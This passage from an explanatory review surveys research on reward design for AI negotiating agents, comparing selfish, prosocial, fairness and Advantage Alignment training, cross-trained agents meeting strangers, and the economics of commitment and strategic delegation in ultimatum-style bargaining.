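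This reference sets the shape of the reward. The agent's reward rises along an S-shaped curve, from 0 for a worthless deal to 1 for the best possible outcome, and the curve is steepest at the reference. In the negotiation between Alice and Bob, the best envy-free deal for Alice gives her the books and balls, worth 8 points. The researchers' formula then assigns these rewards:

| Alice's points | Plain own share | Reward with a fair reference of 8 |
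|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Alice's reward never falls when she gets ahead of Bob, so this is an own-share reward on a different scale. In this example it should make her tougher. Suppose she can have 6 points now or hold out for 8 and risk getting nothing. A plain own-share agent should hold out only if its chance of success is above 75%, but with the fair reference, a 52% chance is enough. Bob's reference is also 8 points, from the hat and one ball, and no deal gives both of them 8.

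Training raised the model's average score from 0.58 to 0.66 in Deal or No Deal, from 0.48 to 0.50 in CaSiNo and from 0.48 to 0.59 in job interviews. These gains show that the model learned to represent its owner better, but they are not evidence that a fairness reward produces fairer deals.

#### A bonus for equal payoffs

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness reward directly, using much simpler learners, in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*. They simulated an ultimatum game in which the proposer offers 30%, 50% or 80% of the money and the responder sets one of the same three values as its minimum. Both players receive a fairness bonus whenever their payoffs are equal. Each learner keeps one table of expected payoffs and another of expected bonuses, then chooses the action with the highest weighted average of the two.

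Proposers offered half about 85% of the time even without any weight on fairness. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* explains that a responder that values future rewards can gain by refusing low offers, because refusals force the proposer to offer more. Adding the fairness bonus raised the share of even offers towards 100%.

With a bonus of 0.2 and a fairness weight of 0.2, the responders mostly demanded at least half. At a weight of 0.5, they more often set their minimum at 30%, but at 0.8 they again favoured a minimum of half.

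A single-round calculation fits the change between the two higher weights. At a weight of 0.5, accepting 30% is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the responder, while refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, because both players then get zero, which Zhang and colleagues count as equal. At a weight of 0.8, accepting is worth only 0.06 and refusing 0.16. At the middle weight, proposers almost always offer half anyway, so the responder loses little by having a low minimum. But if training stopped there, a selfish proposer could offer 30% and expect the responder to accept.

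A bonus for equality also does not by itself encourage deals. When the learners cared only about fairness, responders chose all three minimums about equally often, including the 80% minimum, which makes them refuse an even split. A designer can avoid this by giving the bonus only when the two sides reach an agreement.

#### Moral rewards and imitation of moral choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained language models on a moral standard that does not compare payoffs. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of the best choices for either a selfish player or a moral one, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In tests that included an ultimatum game with equal and unequal offers, the trained models behaved more consistently than the original. Because the models learned by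 imitating examples, the results do not show what a model would learn by bargaining for a moral reward.

Lu and colleagues' moral model could cost its owner money. When instructions emphasised competition in a simulated market with two sellers, it set prices well below the level at which two self-interested sellers would settle. The selfish model priced at that level.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players choose whether to cooperate and cannot make offers. It adds a score from another language model, which rates the moral reasoning behind each choice. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes earlier findings that moral training can increase cooperation but may also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. Hughes and colleagues reported the same weakness in 2018.

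The effect of a fairness reward would also depend on how the model behaves before training. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates a β of 0.54 and an α of 0.45 for Google's Gemma model in ultimatum games. With that β, the model should offer an equal split even when there is no risk of refusal. The estimate of α is less convincing because it implies that the model would refuse offers below about 24%, but the paper reports that it accepts any positive offer. For a model like this, a penalty for being ahead might change little, while a penalty for being behind could teach it to refuse poor deals.

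## When agents trained on different rewards meet

A developer usually trains a negotiating agent against a copy of itself or a single partner. Once in use, the agent meets counterparts that other developers trained, often on different rewards. Several experiments so far suggest that this can cause problems. Liu and colleagues' own-share buyer closed fewer deals with an unfamiliar GPT-5.4 seller. Some of Chawla and colleagues' selfish agents held out against each other until the message limit, and in Cao and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents took almost everything from prosocial ones.

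### Six contract clauses

*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) provides the most complete comparison of rewards across training runs. Its agents are small neural networks trained to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause is worth a positive or negative number of points to each side. An agent's positive values add up to 12 and its negative values to −12, so it can score at most 12. The agents take turns proposing a set of clauses and reach a deal when one repeats the other's latest proposal. The talks fail if there is no deal after 30 proposals.

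The agent makes its proposals by changing clauses in the other side's last proposal. The network sets how many clauses to change, and a fixed rule then makes the changes that gain the agent the most points.

In one negotiation, agent A valued clause 2 at 12 points and agent B valued clause 6 at 12. All other values were negative. A contract with only clause 2 would give A 12 points and B −6, while a contract with both clauses would give A 11 and B 6.

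The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The reward the researchers call prosocial is also the agent's own points, but only if the deal is Pareto-optimal and gives both sides a positive score. Any other deal earns −0.5. Failing to agree earns −0.5 under both rewards. A selfish A would therefore prefer the contract with only clause 2, while a prosocial A would be penalised for it. A prosocial agent earns nothing for the other side's points, so its reward is not joint surplus. Among the deals that meet both conditions, it should still prefer the one that gives it the most points.

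Sunder and colleagues trained a selfish pair, a prosocial pair and a mixed pair, each in 500,000 games. They then tested the agents in 30,000 negotiations per pairing, first with their training partners and then with agents from other pairs.

| Pair | Trained together | Agreement | Optimal deals | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | Yes | 88.3% | 74.9% | 0.54 and 0.69 |
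| Selfish and selfish | No | 59.0% | 55.8% | 0.42 and 0.48 |
| Prosocial and prosocial | Yes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Prosocial and prosocial | No | 98.0% | 62.6% | 0.51 and 0.68 |
| Selfish and prosocial | Yes | 91.9% | 86.7% | 0.73 and 0.55 |
| Selfish and prosocial | No | 90.0–93.0% | 64.3–69.8% | 0.70–0.75 and 0.44–0.50 |

*Scores are fractions of the 12-point maximum. Optimal deals are Pareto-optimal and good for both sides, as a share of all negotiations. The deals with the highest totals would average 0.70 per side.*

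Two selfish agents that trained together usually reached a deal because one of them had learned to give way, which is why their scores were unequal. The 59.0% agreement rate was for two selfish agents from different runs, both of which had learned to expect concessions. One had trained with a prosocial partner that conceded easily, and the other had trained with a selfish partner that learned to give way. The researchers always took the higher-scoring agent from a pair with the same reward, and the agreement rate might have been higher if they had used the lower-scoring agent from the selfish pair.

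The deals that these two agents did close had an average combined value of about 1.53, above the 1.40 average for the best deals across the whole test set. The agents therefore seem to have agreed mainly when their interests already matched.

The prosocial agents, by contrast, agreed with strangers almost every time, but the deals were worse than those they made with their training partners because they tended to leave in clauses that hurt both sides. With the values in the example above, two prosocial agents signed a contract that also contained clause 4, which lowered each agent's score by a point. A selfish agent and a prosocial one, given the same values, left the clause out. Sunder and colleagues explain that a selfish agent will not accept such a clause, which may be why the mixed pair had the highest share of optimal deals.

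Selfish agents outscored prosocial ones in every pairing. But an owner cares about the agent's own points, and the selfish reward's effect on those points depended on the counterpart. Against an agent from the prosocial pair, the selfish agents scored 0.71 and 0.75, while the other prosocial agent scored 0.68. Against the higher-scoring agent from the selfish pair, the other selfish agent scored 0.42, while the prosocial agents scored 0.44 and 0.50.

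The researchers also built a fifth agent that chose, at each turn, among the other four agents' proposals, and rewarded it for the sum of both sides' scores. It learned a fixed sequence of selfish proposals, then prosocial ones, and never used the toughest agent's proposals. It scored 0.54 against the toughest agent, more than any of the others did in the stranger tests. However, it had trained against all four agents, so they were not strangers to it.

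### Wins and points against people

Sunder and colleagues then had 38 of their co-workers negotiate with all five agents. The results show that counting wins can be misleading.

| Agent | Agreement | Agent's score | Person's score | Agent's score per deal | Deals the agent won | Deals the person won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish partner | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 60.5% | 21.1% |
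| Selfish, prosocial partner | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 68.5% | 20.5% |
| Prosocial, selfish partner | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 40.2% | 52.2% |
| Prosocial, prosocial partner | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 36.7% | 51.1% |
| Mixed proposals | 88.3% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 47.0% | 44.6% |

*The partner is the one from training. The score per deal divides the agent's score by the agreement rate, assuming that failed talks count as zero. The remaining deals were ties.*

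The selfish agents were far ahead in wins, but all five agents finished within 0.04 of one another in points, which is too small a gap to mean much with about 100 games per agent. The selfish agents took more from each deal but lost that advantage when talks failed.

The percentages also correspond to whole numbers of games only if the researchers counted wins among completed deals. The first agent in the table, for example, played 103 games, completed 76 deals and won 46 of them, or 60.5%. Over all games, the selfish agents won 45% and 50%, and the prosocial agents won 32% and 37%. Leaving out failed talks makes a hard bargainer look more successful, because the negotiations it ruins do not lower its win rate.

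The selfish reward mainly affected the other side's result. People scored about 30% less against the selfish agents than against the prosocial ones, while the agents' owner gained almost nothing. A company that chose its agent by how often it won would therefore impose a large loss on its customers for little or no profit.

The experiment may understate what a selfish agent can earn. The researchers told people to maximise their own scores but rewarded them for each game in which they outscored the agent. People had little reason to accept a deal that would leave them behind, so the selfish agents may have faced more refusals than they would from people bargaining only for points.

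### Agents with different ideas of a good outcome

Two agents that both aim for a good joint outcome can still fail to reach one because they disagree about which outcome is good. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky, at the same time. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

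Bach has the higher joint surplus, with payoffs of 4 and 1 that total 5, compared with 2 and 2 for Stravinsky, which total 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash product is highest when the players choose by tossing a coin that both can see, because their average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. If one developer trains the first player to maximise the total and another trains the second to maximise the lower payoff, the two agents choose different concerts and get nothing, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

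The same thing could happen to the two companies that share a machine for 12 hours a week. If A's agent insists on equal shares of each side's best outcome, it asks for 6 hours. If B's agent insists on equal gains over no deal, it asks for 7. Each can defend its request as fair, but the requests add up to 13 hours.

#### The coin game

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem in a video game with two kinds of coins. Both players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one benefits more than the other. A player can collect the other kind alone if the coin matches its colour. The players' total reward is highest if they always take the cooperation coin. Under a fairness standard, the disadvantaged player may also take its own coin from time to time.

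Each agent learned to cooperate in a way that maximised its standard, and to punish by minimising the other player's reward. It switched to punishment when the other player seemed to cheat. One standard was the sum of both payoffs. The other subtracted a penalty for inequality, based on the same kind of fading totals that Hughes and colleagues used. The table gives the score for each pairing, where 1 is the best possible outcome by at least one standard and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

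| First player's standard | Second player: total | Second player: fairness | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Fairness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation fell to 0.12 when the first player followed the standard of total reward and the second followed fairness, but it was 0.92 when they swapped standards. Stastny and colleagues do not explain the difference, but punishment is probably the cause. If the player that benefits more follows total reward, it may treat the other's solo coins as cheating and punish them. When that player follows fairness instead, it allows solo coins that its partner never tries to take. Stastny and colleagues did find that agents mistook some fair play for cheating.

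Independently trained agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A developer who tests an agent only in such games would miss failures to cooperate that arise in other games.

#### The cost of flexibility

The agents in the "either" row and column accept both standards. Before punishing, such an agent checks whether the other player's moves fit a different accepted standard. If they do, it picks a standard again at random instead of retaliating. Giving the first player this flexibility raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91.

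But a flexible agent always follows the standard of an inflexible one. In the concert game, a flexible first player gets 2 against a counterpart committed to Stravinsky, but could get 4 with a more accommodating one. Each developer therefore has a reason to want the other side's agent to be the flexible one.

Stastny and colleagues prove a limit on how far an agent can escape this tradeoff. Their result assumes that under each standard, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the players follow different standards, each can get at most the lower of the two payoffs it would get if both followed the same standard. In the concert game, the limits are 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. If the first player could get more than 2 by following its own standard against a partner that follows Stravinsky, it would gain by leaving the Stravinsky arrangement, which the assumption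 rules out. An agent that does better than this against strangers must give up some protection against exploitation.

The agents in this study knew each other's payoffs and could not talk. Negotiating language models could discuss which standard to apply before they discuss the deal. The paper suggests training agents to do this but does not try it.

### Keeping the reward and changing the learning rule

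A developer can keep the agent's own payoff as the reward and change how the agent learns from its effect on others, instead of adding the other side's payoff to the reward. Piche and colleagues tested this with language models in three games of ten rounds each: the coin game with hidden rock-paper-scissors hands, the item-division game with public values, and the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. The researchers renamed the two moves A and B so that the models would not simply recall the famous game.

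Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy in every game under ordinary training on their own payoff. In the dilemma, their payoffs all started above the greedy payoff and gradually fell towards it. In the coin game, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

Advantage Alignment, the method that weights the other side's results by the agent's own recent history, changes how much credit a move receives in training:

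credit = a + βγ·b·h.

Here a is how much better than average the move turned out for the agent, b is the same quantity for the other side, and h is a running total of the agent's earlier values of a, with older values counting less. The setting β controls the strength of the added term, and γ is a discount factor.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, as in the item-division game. A generous claim leaves the agent 0.5 worse off and the other side 1 better off. If the agent did better than average by 1 in the previous round, and only that round counts, h is 0.9. The credit is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.31, so training makes the claim more likely. If the agent did worse than average by 1, the credit is −1.31, and training makes the claim less likely.

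#### Payoffs and resistance to exploitation

In the item-division game, pairs trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 109.8 points each, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy pairs averaged 82.5. Against a greedy opponent, the trained agent scored 82.0 and the opponent 86.5. A program that always cooperated scored 68.3 against the same opponent, which scored 141.7. However, the trained agents took some advantage of the program that always cooperated, scoring 134 to its 102.7.

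Training a new agent to profit from a fixed opponent is a harder test of that opponent's exploitability than pairing it with a fixed program that bargains hard, because the new agent can search for weaknesses. In the coin game, a 7-billion-parameter model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps. In a single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after about 150 steps. When the fixed opponent was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate, because that was the most profitable response it found.

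Instructions alone did not achieve the same result. The researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. The instruction worked in the dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games.

During training, the researchers also used saved earlier versions of each agent as some of its opponents. Without these versions, the average in the item-division game fell from 111.4 to 82.7, almost exactly the greedy payoff. When the researchers kept these versions but removed the added credit term, the agents became greedy in all three games.

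Advantage Alignment is also sensitive to its settings. Agents become greedy if β is too small, but if it is too large, an agent can earn credit by doing badly, because the added term is positive when both b and h are negative. With the settings used for Qwen, all three runs on another 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, collapsed and produced malformed text. The method needs the other side's payoffs during training, which a simulator can supply but real negotiations usually cannot. Its effect on negotiation breakdowns is unknown, because none of the three games can end without an outcome.

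#### More varied training partners

Agents may learn to cooperate without a special learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks on their own payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and the rest against simple programs, whose randomly set probabilities of cooperating depended on the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

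Agents trained this way learned to cooperate, but agents that trained only against each other, or were told who their opponent was, ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps and tested each one separately. An agent that meets many unknown opponents has to work out each one's behaviour and adapt to it during the game. Another agent can exploit this adaptability by making cooperation the best response while cooperating less itself. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards more cooperation, and training reinforces the change.

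The two studies differ on whether varied partners are enough to prevent greed. Earlier versions of the same agent did not prevent it in the experiments by Piche and colleagues, but random programs did in those by Weis and colleagues. Earlier versions of a greedy agent may be too much alike. The studies also used very different models, and neither dilemma includes offers or refusals, so it is unclear whether varied partners would have the same effect on bargaining.

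Even a good mix of training partners can omit something important about the market. In the tournament reported in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a negotiator trained only in isolated talks made far fewer matches once rival agents competed for the same limited demand. Another version, trained against rivals, avoided this drop but failed because some of its inputs had different values in the tournament than in training.

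### Commitment to refusing low offers

When a reward makes an agent refuse profitable offers, the agent's owner loses the money it turns down, but can gain if the other side expects the refusals and offers more. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains these direct and indirect effects for social preferences in general. Economists call this kind of predictable refusal a commitment. Strategic delegation is their term for sending a representative whose incentives differ from one's own in order to get a better deal.

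In the ten-coin example, a selfish counterpart that knows the agent's reward offers 1 coin to an own-share agent, 4 to an inequity-averse agent (α = 0.75) and 6 to a margin agent. The last three columns of the table show how many coins each agent's owner gets from a single final offer, both in this case and in others where the counterpart knows less.

| What the counterpart knows | Counterpart's offer | Own share | Inequity aversion | Margin |
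|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reward | 1, 4 or 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Nothing, and it assumes an own-share agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| That 20% of agents are inequity-averse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| That 50% of agents are inequity-averse | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

*In the last two rows, nearly all the other agents have an own-share reward, and the counterpart cannot tell the agents apart.*

If the counterpart assumes every agent is an own-share agent, the tougher agents earn nothing. An inequity-averse agent earns 4 coins when the counterpart identifies it and nothing otherwise, while an own-share agent always earns 1, so the inequity-averse agent earns more on average only if it is identified more than a quarter of the time. Being identified also doesn't help an agent if the counterpart cannot act on that knowledge, for example because it always makes the same offer.

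The last two rows show what happens when the counterpart knows only the mix of agents. An offer of 1 coin leaves it with 9 if the agent accepts, and an offer of 4 leaves it with 6. It should therefore offer 4 once more than a third of agents would refuse 1. Own-share agents then also receive 4 coins, without having to refuse anything.

#### Evolved preferences for refusing

This free-riding problem makes it puzzling that people refuse low offers from strangers. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, showed that a preference for refusing them can spread even when nobody can recognise it in an individual. Players in their model act rationally on their preferences, and preferences that lead to higher material payoffs become more common. A proposer can offer either half or the smallest possible amount. Some responders accept anything,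 while others enjoy refusing an unfair offer. Proposers know only how common the two types are.

In a hypothetical group of five, each player makes one offer to each of the others. A low offer is 1 coin out of ten. Four players accept any offer, and one refuses low offers. All five do best by making low offers.

- The player who refuses collects 9 coins from each of its four offers and nothing as a responder, for a total of 36.
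- Each of the others collects 9 coins from three offers, has one refused, and gets 4 coins as a responder, for a total of 31.

A player who refuses the offer loses 1 coin, while the proposer loses 9. With these amounts, refusing leads to a higher relative payoff in any group of fewer than ten, so the preference for refusing spreads. As refusals become more common, proposers eventually do better by offering half. In larger groups the advantage disappears, because the refuser loses 1 coin with every proposer it meets, while each accepting player loses 9 coins only once because of it.

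The lone refuser is a poor example for the owner of one agent to follow, however, because it earned 36 coins and would have earned 40 by accepting every offer. Much like an agent with a high win rate, it did well only in comparison with the others. Its owner would earn more coins only if refusals became common enough to change the offers.

Huck and Oechssler found the opposite when evolution acted on fixed strategies instead of preferences. Once everyone offers half, players who would accept anything do as well as those who would refuse low offers, because nobody makes one. The players who accept anything can then become more common by chance, which makes low offers profitable again. An agent trained on its own share has a similar weakness. An inequality penalty gives it a lasting reason to refuse low offers, but it can learn from that penalty only if it still meets such offers in training.

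Imitators are another threat. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) notes that results of this kind usually depend on preferences being at least partly visible, so players who display a preference they do not have can undermine them. An own-share agent could announce that it refuses anything below 4 coins and then accept 1. Counterparts would soon learn to ignore such announcements, including honest ones. An owner would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a record of past refusals. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes a related objection to the evolutionary models but adds that imitators may themselves be at a disadvantage, because more complex strategies are harder to learn and carry out.

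#### Experiments on visible and hidden commitments

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, had people play the ultimatum game through delegates. Using a delegate helped either player when the other side could see the delegate's incentives. But when the proposer could not observe the responder's delegation, the responder received less, because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers.

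AI agents may face a similar expectation. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), proposers labelled as human offered about 3.3 points to opponents labelled as human and 2.4 to those labelled as AI agents. When the label described an AI acting as someone's delegate, they offered about 3.2 and 2.5. An agent that refuses low offers would therefore have to overcome this expectation before its owner could benefit.

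Visible commitments can also prevent breakdowns. In an experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros, and the proposer received 2 euros if they failed to agree. In one version, the responder first announced a binding minimum. A responder who cared only about money should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer no worse off than without a deal, but most demanded about half. In the late rounds of this version, almost every pair reached a deal. Failures remained common in the ordinary ultimatum game, where the proposer had to guess what the responder would accept.

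People may be more restrained when they commit in advance. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than in person. But it also cites evidence that delegation can encourage selfishness and cheating.

In another version of the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, both players could commit at the same time. They therefore risked binding themselves to demands that could not both be met, a problem the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1956. The players largely avoided this because both tended to commit to an even split.
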